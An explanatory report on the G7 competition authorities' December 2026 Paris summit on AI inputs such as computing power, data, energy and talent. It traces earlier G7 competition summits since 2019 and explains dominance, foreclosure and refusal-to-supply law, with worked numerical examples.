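# The G7 Competition Summit on AI Inputs, Paris, December 2026

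## The Paris summit of 4 December 2026 and the competition rules behind it

On 4 December 2026 the competition authorities of the G7, a group of seven large industrialised countries and the European Union, met government representatives in Paris to discuss competition in the key inputs to artificial intelligence (AI). A competition authority is a public body that enforces the law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers. AI inputs are the things a firm needs to build or run AI models, such as computing power, data, energy and skilled staff. The concern behind the meeting is that a few companies may come to control inputs every AI developer needs, and so influence who can compete with them.

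France held the G7's rotating presidency in 2026. The Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), France's independent competition authority, hosted the summit with the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control.

### What the hosts published

The Autorité de la concurrence published a press release and two short notices on the day of the summit. The English notice, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the date, city, hosts and theme. The French notice, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), adds that the summit was for both competition authorities and government representatives. The notices contain no programme, speakers' names or conclusions. They do not indicate whether the US agencies attended or whether the participants adopted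 a communiqué, the joint statement that concludes many G7 meetings.

The format at least tells us which bodies had a seat. The G7 Research Group's *Ministerial and Other Meetings*, a web page at the University of Toronto, lists nine G7 competition authorities:

| G7 member | Competition authority |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| European Union | European Commission, Directorate-General for Competition |
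| Japan | Japan Fair Trade Commission |
| Germany | Bundeskartellamt |
| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority |
| France | Autorité de la concurrence |
| Italy | Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato |
| Canada | Competition Bureau |

The DGCCRF is not on that list. However, a French paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, describes the Autorité and the DGCCRF together as France's competition authorities (*Intelligence artificielle et dynamique concurrentielle sur les marchés en aval*, 2025).

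US attendance at the Paris summit cannot be assumed. In 2024 the FTC announced that it and the Justice Department had taken part in that year's summit, and that its chair had joined in the communiqué. A year later, the photo caption in Competition Bureau Canada's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) listed seven officials, none from a US agency. This is weak evidence that the US was absent in 2025, since officials can attend a summit and miss the photograph, and it has no direct bearing on Paris. But most of the companies that matter for AI inputs are American, so without the US agencies the discussion would have lacked the authorities closest to those companies.

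### The G7 and the mandate for the meeting

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union (Autorité de la concurrence, *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing*, 2025). It has no founding treaty and cannot make law. The seven countries take turns holding the presidency for a year. The country holding it chooses the themes and hosts a leaders' summit and several smaller meetings of ministers and officials. Canada held the presidency in 2025, and the United States takes over in 2027.

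The competition summit is one of the G7's smaller meetings, part of a series that grew out of a French initiative in 2019, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). In October 2025, the French side promised another summit in a statement the Autorité published at the end of the Canadian one. The subject seems to have been chosen by the enforcers, not by ministers. In its annual report for 2025, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) wrote that the G7 competition authorities would discuss access to AI's key resources in Paris in December, on the Autorité's own initiative.

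The G7's digital and technology ministers then backed the summit in a declaration adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). The declaration covers AI security, adoption by small firms, energy use and the protection of minors online over several pages, and mentions the competition summit in one sentence. In it, the ministers welcomed a "G7 Digital Competition Summit" that "will examine competition in AI inputs, e.g., computing power, data, energy, and talent".

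That sentence carries limited weight, because digital ministers do not run competition authorities and to "welcome" a meeting is not to instruct anyone. The ministers introduced the four inputs with "e.g.", so they are examples, not a full list or a record of what the officials in Paris went on to discuss. The Autorité's list in the annual report has five entries: data, computing power, cloud infrastructure, energy and talent. The ministers may have counted the cloud under computing power, since cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. Listing the two separately still affects which firms get attention, because a few companies design the chips, while a partly different set buys them in bulk and rents out access to them.

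The declaration's longer passages also treat some of the inputs in ways that have little to do with competition. On energy, the ministers acknowledged that wider use of AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids, and they called for reliable supply, modern grids and more efficient use. The passage does not address firms that hold electricity or grid capacity and keep rivals from it. On data, the ministers backed flows across borders that respect privacy, intellectual property and trade secrets. An authority that wanted to make a company share its data would face each of those limits. The passage on AI openness comes closest to a competition argument, because the ministers expected clearer terms for "open" AI to help give users access to a wider range of models.

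Between the declaration and the competition summit, the G7 leaders met in France in June, where national dependence was more of a concern than competition law. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch on AI, together with smaller developers such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The week before, Anthropic had withdrawn its most advanced models from all customers to comply with a US government order barring non-Americans from using them. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that the episode showed how exposed Europe, Canada and others would be if they lost access. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries need to "build out and diversify".

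Competition law would not have applied to that order, because a government issued it and the tools available to the officials who met in December cover only the conduct of companies. The two concerns still overlap, since a customer with several good suppliers is safer both from a supplier that abuses its position and from a government that cuts one supplier off. The Autorité made this connection in its annual report, which gave avoiding technological dependence as one reason for competition policy to deal with AI.

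### What a competition authority does

Most competition authorities can investigate firms, order them to change their behaviour, and review mergers. Many can impose fines themselves, while others, including the US Department of Justice, have to persuade a court to impose them. Some also study markets and publish advice, which is not binding but can inform later cases or laws.

In July 2026, the Autorité used this advisory power on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it opened the inquiry in January, built its own AI agents to test with shopping questions, and concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 percent of the world market. In *Agents d'IA* (2026), the Autorité judged the sector too young for firm predictions. It encouraged public authorities to apply the existing rules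 in full, and companies to let their services work together, let users take their data elsewhere, and adopt open standards.

G7 competition authorities differ in how independent they are from their governments. France's Autorité de la concurrence describes itself as an independent institution in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). In the United States, the Justice Department has always been part of the executive, while Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. But Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* (September 2026) reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. The American position at a G7 competition meeting is therefore likely to be close to the administration's, whichever agency presents it.

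### Market power, dominance and foreclosure

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms for a lasting period without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. Suppose a cloud company rents out 100 units of computing power at €10 each, and each unit costs it €6 to provide. Its profit is €400. If it raises the price to €11, it earns €5 on each unit it still rents out, so its profit rises as long as it keeps more than 80 of the 100 units. It might keep only 50 if customers can easily switch providers, reducing its profit to €250, or 95 if they have no alternative, increasing its profit to €475. A company with market power can also worsen its terms without raising the rental price, for example by making customers wait longer for the newest chips or charging them to move data out.

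Dominance is the legal term for the degree of market power at which EU law, and laws modelled on it, place special duties on a firm. Authorities look first at market shares and then at what might constrain the firm, such as new entrants, strong buyers or customers who can switch easily. In EU case law, a stable share above half of the market normally points to dominance. A concentrated market doesn't necessarily have a dominant firm. The 84 percent figure for AI agents is the combined share of three competing firms, and an equal split would give each about 28 percent. One of them could still be dominant, but the combined share doesn't show whether one is. A high share is also weak evidence of dominance in a market where the leader changes every few months.

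The authority has to define the market before it can calculate a company's share of it, and in cases about AI inputs the main dispute will often be over that definition. A company with most of the sales of one kind of AI chip has a small share of the sales of all chips. The definition depends on which products customers would switch to if the price went up.

Foreclosure is conduct that shuts rivals out of a market, or weakens them, by denying or worsening their access to inputs or customers. It is the harm that comes up most often with AI inputs because many firms that supply an input also compete with their customers. For example, a cloud company that trains its own AI models also rents computing power to other developers. Such a company is vertically integrated, meaning that it operates at several stages of production. It could refuse to serve a rival or, more subtly, serve the rival late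 or keep the best hardware for its own use.

Close ties between stages of production often benefit customers too, so authorities do not simply forbid them. According to an OECD summary of a discussion among officials and experts, arrangements that link the layers of the AI industry can improve coordination, raise returns on research and make supply steadier. The risks it lists include limited or delayed access to essential inputs, unequal access to new technology and tied sales. Participants observed that access to computing power had become an important source of advantage for the firms that build on it. If they are right, when a developer gets its chips may matter as much as the price it pays for them.

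### Agreements, abuses and mergers

Competition law has three main tools, and the oldest targets agreements between rivals. Rivals may not fix prices, share out customers or agree to hold back output. EU law also expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, but it allows an agreement that benefits consumers if the restriction is no greater than necessary and real competition survives. US courts condemn price-fixing outright and weigh most other agreements case by case.

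Some AI developers want to agree among themselves to limit AI development for safety reasons, and have asked Washington for exemptions from antitrust law (the American name for competition law) so that they can. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubt is reasonable on its face, because a promise by the leading firms not to outpace one another would also spare them the cost of competing. But the safety argument might also be right, and a ban that ignored it could prevent useful cooperation. In September 2026, another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers need to hear more about such collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

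The rules against abuse of dominance can apply to a single powerful firm, even without an agreement between firms. A company may lawfully hold a dominant position, for example by offering a better product, but it may not misuse that position. Benoît Coeuré, the president of the Autorité, applied this to AI inputs in comments to a panel of economists. He argued that control of the inputs may let large technology companies entrench their market power, foreclose the market for large language models and extract value from the businesses and people who use them (Coeuré, 2024). Foreclosure would be an exclusionary abuse, which harms rivals and through them customers. Extracting value would be an exploitative abuse, which harms customers directly through unfair prices or terms.

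Bundling, which Coeuré gave as an example, can exclude rivals or exploit customers. If a firm dominant in office software adds its own AI assistant to every subscription and raises the price, a customer who prefers another company's assistant has to pay for both, so the rival loses sales for reasons unrelated to quality. A customer who wants no assistant pays for one anyway. That customer's complaint could succeed in Europe but would be much less likely to in the United States, where the law against monopolisation does not treat a high price as an offence in itself. Either way, the authority has to define the market and prove both dominance and abuse, usually after the conduct has begun and often over several years.

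Under merger control, companies must notify the authority of deals above certain thresholds, usually based on turnover, and wait before completing them. The authority has to predict a deal's effects rather than prove past wrongdoing. It can clear the deal, attach conditions or block it (in the United States, it asks a court to block it). If a large cloud company wanted to buy a developer of AI models, for instance, the authority would ask whether the merged firm would still rent computing power to competing developers on good terms. It might then approve the deal on condition that the firm did so.

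Sales-based notification thresholds can miss AI deals, because a young developer can be worth billions while its sales are still small. France raised its thresholds in September 2026. That change alone would let more such deals go unnoticed, but Option Finance reports that companies can still face review afterwards. It also reports that the Autorité is preparing to revise its approach to give more weight to a merger's economic benefits, and that Coeuré is urging companies to document those benefits from the first phase of a review.

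A company can also gain influence over another without buying it. The French authorities told the OECD that the Autorité, in an earlier opinion on generative AI, had taken an interest in minority shareholdings, where an investor holds less than half of a company. Merger rules in the EU, France and Italy apply to changes of control, so they may not cover a large investment that comes with a supply contract but few votes. The other G7 members can review some stakes that don't give the investor control. In the United Kingdom, for example, "material influence" is enough, and German law covers a holding of 25 percent.

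## G7 competition summits since 2019 and what they can decide

Competition authorities get their powers from national or EU law. The G7 has none of these powers, so its competition summits can produce only discussion and documents. The Paris summit was the seventh since 2019, and the documents from the first six show how far the members could agree.

The table below combines the hosts' announcements with the University of Toronto's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings*, which lists the meetings and their documents.

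| Date | City | Main subject | Main documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2019 | Paris | The digital economy | Common Understanding |
| November 2021 | London | Digital markets | First compendium |
| October 2022 | Berlin | Enforcement and legal reform in digital markets | Updated compendium |
| November 2023 | Tokyo | Digital markets and new technologies | First communiqué, updated compendium |
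| October 2024 | Rome | Generative AI | Communiqué, discussion paper, OECD note |
| October 2025 | Ottawa | Algorithmic pricing | Updated compendium, OECD note |

A summit compendium opens with a joint summary, and then each authority describes its recent cases, new expertise and changes to its law. A communiqué is much shorter but harder to write, because the members have to agree on a single text.

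### From the digital economy to AI

Competition was not on the G7's agenda before the French presidency of 2019. In a speech to the finance ministers, *Sommet des ministres des finances du G7* (2019), Isabelle de Silva, then president of the Autorité, explained how it was added. The French proposed the work in 2018, and the heads of the agencies then met in Paris, on the sidelines of OECD meetings and at a conference in Colombia. They drafted a text from each agency's contributions, seeking the widest possible consensus, and adopted it on 5 June 2019 as the Common Understanding on Competition and the Digital Economy. The finance ministers welcomed it at Chantilly on 18 July, according to Competition Bureau Canada's *G7 competition authorities reach a common understanding of the challenges* (2019).

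The text stated that digital markets bring large benefits if they stay competitive, that existing competition law is flexible enough to deal with them, that governments should check that their own rules don't protect incumbents, and that authorities should cooperate more across borders. De Silva conceded that the agencies might differ on how to handle particular digital issues, but said they shared a diagnosis. At later summits, the G7 likewise described the problem and left each member to choose its own remedy.

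The authorities did not meet in 2020, when the United States held the presidency and the pandemic disrupted most diplomacy. In April 2021, the G7's digital ministers revived the work by inviting the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to convene the agencies, as Computer Weekly reported. The two-day summit also included authorities from Australia, India, South Africa and South Korea. In its *2021 Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets*, the CMA said that the agencies' work had much in common.

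In 2019, authorities found that they generally had the tools they needed, but by 2021 there was a growing consensus that they needed additional powers, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Tackling the global challenges of digital markets*. In a separate G7 statement in December 2021, government policymakers set themselves the aim of a "globally coherent approach" to competition policy.

ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, took the European Commission's absence from a statement issued after the London summit as a sign of a transatlantic dispute over digital regulation. The EU had refused to discuss its planned Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties in advance on the largest digital platforms, in its competition dialogue with the United States, and that refusal is decent evidence of a dispute. The Commission's absence from the statement is much weaker evidence, at least if ITIF meant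 the CMA's *Joint Statement from UK Competition and Markets Authority, U.S. FTC and DOJ* (2021). That statement followed a discussion of cooperation between the UK and US agencies, and its title mentions no other G7 authority.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt and economy ministry hosted enforcers and policymakers together in Berlin in October 2022. The G7's *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2022) described the authorities' concerns and approaches as "remarkably similar" and said that so many agencies had never before prioritised the same markets and conduct. The authorities were judging their own work, but the cases they describe support that judgement, since most of the authorities had investigated or studied digital advertising, app stores or online marketplaces.

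Artificial intelligence became a main concern of the summits in Tokyo on 8 November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The participants adopted a communiqué for the first time, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2023). The *Digital Competition Communiqué* (2023) lists the key inputs for large-scale AI as data, a skilled engineering and research workforce, and computing resources, including cloud services. The participants warned that developers who could not get these inputs might be unable to compete, which would reduce innovation and harm consumers.

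The G7 had therefore named three of the four inputs, all but energy, two and a half years before the digital ministers listed them in 2026. In Tokyo the members had also described how a company that controls an input might use it against rivals. It could bundle or tie products, insist on exclusive deals, or favour its own services, and it could use acquisitions and partnerships to make such conduct easier. Coeuré made many of the same points about entrenched market power in 2024.

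The Tokyo participants also stated that current competition law applies to the development and use of AI, and that new AI laws might complement it. The statement about current law addresses the possible argument that AI is too new for existing rules to cover, but leaves open whether those rules work well enough. The participants wrote that they needed to discuss further how "current and new tools" could deal with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

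### The Rome communiqué of 4 October 2024

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, made AI the central theme of the next summit. Thirty-five delegates met behind closed doors in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024, according to the AGCM's *G7 Competition*. On the first day they discussed enforcement and the monitoring of new technology, using a technical paper from an AGCM working group. On the second day they discussed policy, starting from an OECD paper on how regulation and competition enforcement work together to curb the power of large platforms.

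The Autorité de la concurrence listed the main competition concerns the delegates discussed. The first two were concentrated control of crucial inputs and barriers to entry, which are closely linked because a new developer that can't obtain chips or data can't enter the market. The others were companies that are dominant at several layers of the industry, partnerships between large technology companies and young AI firms, and algorithmic collusion, where pricing software helps rivals keep prices high.

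In the communiqué, the members set out guiding principles for competition in AI: fair competition, fair access and opportunity, choice, interoperability, innovation, and transparency and accountability. Applying these principles to an input such as computing power is the easiest way to see what they might require.

- Fair competition would stop a dominant cloud company from using its control of computing power to shut out rival developers.
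- Fair access and opportunity would let a new developer rent that computing power on workable terms.
- Choice would mean that the developer had several suppliers and could leave one for another.
- Interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together, would keep the cost of leaving low.
- Innovation would count in favour of arrangements that lead to better chips, data centres or models, even if they tie companies together.
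- Transparency and accountability would let customers see how a supplier treats them and hold it responsible.

These principles can conflict. If an authority forces a company to share its computing power with rivals, access improves at once, but the company and others like it may invest less in new data centres. A list of principles doesn't settle how much of one to give up for another, which is often the main question in a case.

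The members also raised copyright, consumer protection and privacy, and warned that the risks together could affect "the diversity of voices" and the reliability of information available to the public. Other regulators have the main responsibility for most of those subjects. On competition, the authorities committed to vigorous and timely enforcement. They were more careful about new laws, writing that AI-specific regulation "may help ensure" that companies develop and deploy AI safely, which governments can sign whether or not they want such regulation.

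Several later positions resemble what the members agreed in Rome. Algorithmic collusion was the subject of the Ottawa summit a year later, and control of key inputs was the theme in Paris. The Autorité's July 2026 advice to providers of AI agents favoured open standards and services that work together, in line with the principles of choice and interoperability.

Most of these ideas predated the Rome summit. The Autorité published its study of generative AI in June 2024, and the European Commission held a workshop on the subject that month. In July 2024 the Commission, the CMA and the two US agencies issued a joint statement on AI whose principles were fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Much of what the Rome summit added was the agreement of the remaining G7 members.

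### Ottawa and the missing American delegation

Canada's Competition Bureau and industry department hosted the summit in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025. The subject was algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices automatically. The OECD prepared a background note at Canada's request and published it as *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025).

The OECD found that authorities worry most about collusion, which can take several forms. In the simplest, companies agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016, the CMA ruled against two sellers of posters on Amazon's UK marketplace that had agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to enforce the deal. Competitors can also rely on the same outside supplier, whose software may draw on confidential data from all of them. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which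 sells such software to landlords, on this theory in 2024. One landlord agreed in a proposed settlement to stop using competitors' sensitive data to train or run any pricing model.

Competition law has the most difficulty with pricing programs that learn separately to keep prices high. Parallel pricing generally doesn't break competition law if the companies have had no contact and made no agreement. The OECD found that G7 authorities broadly agreed on the main risks, but it found few cases so far and considered it too early to tell whether enforcement would converge. Its note gives the secretariat's analysis and does not commit the members.

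The authorities also updated the G7's *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), which observes that the large platforms' user data is a critical resource for developing AI and could also reinforce those companies' position. The authorities agreed that enforcement should be timely and flexible, but not on whether new laws were needed. The EU, Germany, the UK and Japan had adopted special rules for digital markets, while the US Justice Department wrote that current antitrust law gave it sufficient tools and cited its wins against Google as proof.

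The University of Toronto lists no communiqué from Ottawa, although the two previous summits each produced one. Competition Bureau Canada named delegates from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but none from the United States. This is better evidence of an American absence than the group photograph, because the host knew who had come. But according to the notice accompanying the CMA's copy of the 2025 compendium, representatives of "the other G7 member states" attended. The Canadian list is probably right, because it is more specific and matches the photograph. The British wording may just be imprecise.

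Neither the Canadian nor the British announcement explains the absence. It can't have been a complete withdrawal from the G7's competition work, because the FTC and the Justice Department contributed chapters to the compendium published the day after the summit.

### What a summit can do

G7 communiqués have political weight but no legal force. No court can order a government to keep a promise made in one, and companies can't sue an authority for failing to act on it. The wording also gives members discretion. In Tokyo, they committed to developing new regulatory frameworks "to the extent necessary", which each member decides for itself.

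Agreement among enforcers doesn't bind judges. The 2022 compendium described a way to review mergers below the usual thresholds, as some purchases of AI start-ups are. The European Commission had begun to accept referrals of such mergers from national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves. France made the first referral, and the EU's General Court upheld the practice in July 2022. The EU's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2024, a month before the Rome summit, because the EU's merger regulation did not allow such referrals.

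A summit can still help the authorities use the same terms. Suppose two authorities are examining a cloud company that also develops AI models. If one compares it with every company that rents out computing power and the other only with those that can train the largest models, they may reach opposite conclusions about its dominance from the same facts. Officials who have discussed how to define that market are less likely to differ by accident. De Silva argued that this also benefits businesses, since a company active worldwide would otherwise face inconsistent demands.

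Officials can also use the summits to prepare cooperation on particular cases, though confidentiality law limits what they can exchange. They can freely compare published data, theories of harm and experience with remedies. An authority generally needs a legal basis or the company's consent to send a company's contracts, internal emails or costs abroad. EU law lets the Commission and the French, German and Italian authorities share confidential evidence with one another. The CMA lost access to that system when the UK left the EU.

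To exchange information about a company, competition authorities in, say, Brussels and Washington usually rely on a waiver, in which the company permits them to discuss its documents. Companies that want approval for a merger often sign one, because it can shorten the review and make contradictory conditions less likely. A company under investigation for abusing its dominance has much less reason to sign. Without a waiver, the two authorities could agree on which questions to ask, but each would have to use its own powers to get the answers.

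The OECD does much of the preparation for the summits. Two days before the authorities adopted their first text, it co-hosted a conference, which the French Ministry of the Economy and Finance's *Conference on Competition and the Digital Economy* (2019) summarises. Under the German and Japanese presidencies it compared the members' new rules for digital markets, and for the Rome summit it studied how those rules combine with ordinary enforcement. The G7 has no permanent staff and its presidency changes every year, so the OECD provides useful continuity by keeping the comparisons up to date. It has no enforcement powers, however, and it writes its G7 papers at the presidency's request.

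### Whether the statements change anything

The summits may only record what the authorities were going to do anyway. If the statements mattered, judges, enforcers and legislators should sometimes cite them. The Justice Department's chapter in the 2025 compendium describes the cases against Google, Apple and RealPage with reference to court rulings, complaints and US guidelines, but does not mention an earlier G7 statement, even though it was written for a G7 publication. The G7 documents do cite one another. The Tokyo communiqué, for example, opens by recalling the texts of 2019 and 2021.

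The order of events also gives reason to doubt that the summits prompted enforcement or legislation. US prosecutors brought a case over price-fixing software in 2015, and the CMA followed in 2016, nine years before the G7 devoted a summit to the subject. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, and Germany's reform took effect in January 2021, both before the first compendium. The UK and Japan passed their digital markets laws in 2024, after several summits, but that alone doesn't show that the summits influenced them.

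Defenders of the summits can reply that shared analysis affects enforcement less visibly, through the questions officials ask and the methods they use. The OECD's note contains an example. In 2021, the CMA published a study of ways to examine a company's algorithm without access to its code, such as collecting prices automatically from a website, or creating simulated users with different profiles and comparing the prices they are offered. Italy's AGCM used both techniques in an inquiry it opened in 2023 into air fares to Sicily and Sardinia. Its preliminary finding was that airlines rarely personalised prices, and that most differences came from booking time and demand. The inquiry also led to a legislative initiative on fares for those routes.

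The OECD describes the Italian techniques as in line with the CMA's proposals, but that doesn't show that the Italians took them from the CMA. Even if they did, they could have read the published study without attending a summit. The example makes it plausible that methods spread between authorities, but it can't show how much the G7 contributes. There is better evidence that the summits affect the agenda, because the concerns that members listed in Tokyo and Rome became the subjects of later meetings. For an investigator, a Paris text that explained how to judge whether a developer has fair access to computing power would be more useful than another promise of vigorous enforcement.

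## When control of an AI input harms competition

To decide whether a developer has fair access to computing power or any other input, an authority needs to know how badly the developer needs it. "Key input" has no standard legal definition. A workable one is that an input is key to a firm if losing it, or getting it on clearly worse terms than competitors do, would leave the firm unable to offer a product that customers treat as a serious alternative. The European Commission took a similar approach in its 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies at different stages of production, treating an input as important if, for example, it makes up a large part of the product's cost or firms could not make or sell the product without it.

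Which inputs are key depends on the product. A developer that trains its own large model needs thousands of advanced chips for months. A company that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model needs that model but not those chips. The Autorité de la concurrence's opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), lists three resources that the supplier of an agent needs: a generative model, good data, and enough computing power for inference (running the model to answer users). A finished model is therefore an input too, and many companies that sell access to one compete with their own customers.

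Developers who complain that they cannot get an input may mean any of four things:

- The input is scarce: buyers want more of it at the current price than suppliers can provide. This can happen even with fifty suppliers.
- The input is expensive, which may only reflect what it costs to produce.
- The input has few suppliers. Two suppliers with spare capacity may still undercut each other until the price is close to cost.
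- A supplier is withholding the input. It could serve a rival at a profit, but it refuses or offers the rival worse terms than it offers similar customers.

A company that controls an AI input forecloses a rival only if it withholds the input from that rival. Suppose a cloud company tells a rival AI developer to wait nine months for chips. The likely explanation is scarcity if customers that don't compete with the cloud company also wait nine months, and withholding if they wait only two. Scarcity and withholding can also occur together, because a company that is short of chips has to turn someone away and may choose its rival.

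### The stricter test of indispensability

Courts are reluctant to make a company supply its competitors, partly because forced sharing can discourage investment and partly because the court may have to decide the price. The EU's highest court therefore set a much stricter test for outright refusals in *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The court held that such a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked, has no objective justification, and concerns an indispensable service, meaning one with no actual or potential substitute.

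The newspaper's case did not meet this test. The paper could reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks, even if those were less convenient. It was not enough for the publisher to show that the paper had too few readers to afford its own network. The publisher would have had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for papers with a circulation comparable to that of the papers the existing network delivered.

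By the same reasoning, a start-up can't prove that computing power is indispensable just by showing that it can't pay for a data centre, because a much larger company might be able to build one. xAI, for example, was founded in 2023 and built a data centre called Colossus. It has since merged with SpaceX, which now rents capacity there to Anthropic. Computing power is a key input for almost every model developer, but it would probably fail the *Bronner* test.

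Later judgments limited the test to fewer cases. In 2021, the court held that the test does not protect a dominant company that grants access on unfair terms. In February 2025, it ruled on Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its system for car displays, work with an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers. Because Google had developed the system for other companies' apps as well as its own, the refusal could be abusive even if the app could survive without Android Auto, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Awkwardly, a company that never opens its facility to others therefore has more legal protection than one that opens it and later refuses access.

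US law is more favourable to suppliers than EU law. In *Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court said it had never recognised an "essential facilities" doctrine and treated a company's freedom to choose its customers as the general rule. The main exception covers a monopolist that gives up short-term profit by ending an arrangement with a competitor. The same refusal to supply could therefore be unlawful in the EU but lawful in the US. In merger control, both EU and US authorities can act without proving that an input is indispensable.

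### The foreclosure argument

Whatever the legal test, the economic argument that a supplier is harming competition has four premises:

1. The supplier has market power over a key input.
2. Rivals who lose the supply can't replace it in time, at similar cost and quality.
3. The supplier gains more by weakening those rivals than it loses in sales to them.
4. Users end up with higher prices, worse products or less choice.

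The best reason to doubt the first premise is that AI changes quickly. A supplier that looks powerful today may face better technology next year, before an authority has finished its investigation. But some stages of production change more slowly than others. Users can try a new assistant in a minute, while a new data centre takes years to plan, connect to the grid and fill with chips. Even brief market power can do lasting damage if rivals run out of money in the meantime.

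As for the second premise, large developers already buy from several suppliers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI has agreements with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, as well as with the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier refused, the others would have a reason to take OpenAI's business. This is good evidence about OpenAI, but a small developer has less to offer a new supplier and may find that the others have no spare capacity. Several of the other suppliers also sell their own AI models, so they may have the same reason to refuse.

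The classic objection to the third premise is that a supplier with real market power doesn't need to exclude rivals, because it can take their profit by charging more for the input. A numerical example of the supplier's choice shows when this works.

### When refusing to supply pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A cloud company has its own AI model and also sells computing power to a rival developer. Each unit of computing costs the company 30 to provide, and it sells the unit to the rival for 50, earning 20. One unit serves one user, and both companies charge users 80. The cloud company therefore earns 50 in total on each user it wins from the rival.

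The rival has 100 users, so the cloud company earns 2,000 by supplying it. If the company refuses and the rival has no alternative, the rival loses all its users and the company loses the 2,000. Refusing is profitable only if more than 40 of those users move to the company's own service. If 60 move, the company earns 3,000, which is 1,000 more than by supplying the rival, but if only 30 move, it earns 1,500, which is 500 less. The break-even share is the margin on a unit sold to the rival divided by the margin on a user won from it, here 20/50, or 40 percent.

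| Margin on a unit sold to the rival | Margin on a user won | Share of lost users needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | More than 40% |
| 35 | 50 | More than 70% |
| 20 | 100 | More than 20% |
| 20 | 25 | More than 80% |
| 20 | 15 | Refusal never pays |

The last row matters for AI because many companies offer their assistants for free and may earn little or nothing on a typical user. On current profits alone, they would earn more by selling computing to rivals. But a company that expects to earn much more from each user later, through subscriptions or advertising, would count some of that future profit in the second column.

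The 40 percent rule assumes that the rival loses all its users. If the rival instead finds another supplier at a somewhat higher price and loses only 20 users, the cloud company still gives up 2,000 but gains only 1,000 even if all 20 switch to it. The second premise matters so much because a rival with a reasonable alternative is usually worth more to the cloud company as a customer than cut off.

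A shortage has the opposite effect. If other customers are waiting for computing power, the cloud company can sell them whatever it doesn't sell to the rival. If it refuses to supply the rival and wins 30 of the rival's users, it needs 30 units to serve them, earning 1,500, and sells the other 70 units elsewhere for a profit of 1,400. It now earns 2,900 instead of 2,000, although it won fewer than 40 percent of the users. Refusal can therefore cost the supplier almost nothing in a shortage. It may also do less harm to competition if the customers who get the 70 units are AI developers.

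The cloud company also has subtler options than refusal. It could raise the rival's price from 50 to 52. If the rival passes on the increase and loses 10 users, the company earns 22 on each of the remaining 90 units, or 1,980, which is 20 less than before. If even one of the 10 lost users moves to its own service, it earns another 50 and comes out ahead. A small price increase, or an equivalent delay, can therefore be profitable when a full refusal would not be, and it would be much harder for an authority to detect.

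The same figures can illustrate the classic objection that the cloud company would earn less by excluding a better rival. Suppose the rival's model is better and its users would pay 90. Computing costs 30, which leaves a profit of 60 per user to divide. The cloud company could charge the rival 82 per unit and earn 52, more than the 50 it earns by serving the user itself, while the rival would keep 8.

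That reasoning holds if the cloud company can charge 82. But a long-term contract may fix a lower price, or the company may not know how much the rival can afford. Excluding the rival may also protect the company's position in computing, since a developer that grows large enough can build its own data centres or design its own chips and stop being a customer. The objection is strong against the claim that suppliers always want to exclude rivals, but weaker in a market where customers may later become competing suppliers.

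Even if exclusion is profitable, the fourth premise needs separate proof, because harm to a rival isn't the same as harm to users. In the original example, the cloud company gets computing at its cost of 30, while the rival pays 50. The company could cut its price to users from 80 to 65 and still earn 35 on each, which would hurt the rival but save users money. Users would also benefit if the company designed its model and data centres to work well together. But the company would have less reason to keep its price at 65 once the rival had left. Whether the price then rose would depend on how many other good developers remained, so an authority has to look at the whole market, not only the firm that complains.

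### What the 84 percent figure measures

The consultation drew around 40 responses, according to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's press release on the opinion. Many came from companies with an interest in the outcome, so the responses are better evidence of possible harms than of how common those harms are.

The Autorité took its figure of more than 84 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from a press report of data from the market research company Sensor Tower. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives the separate shares for May 2026 as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude.

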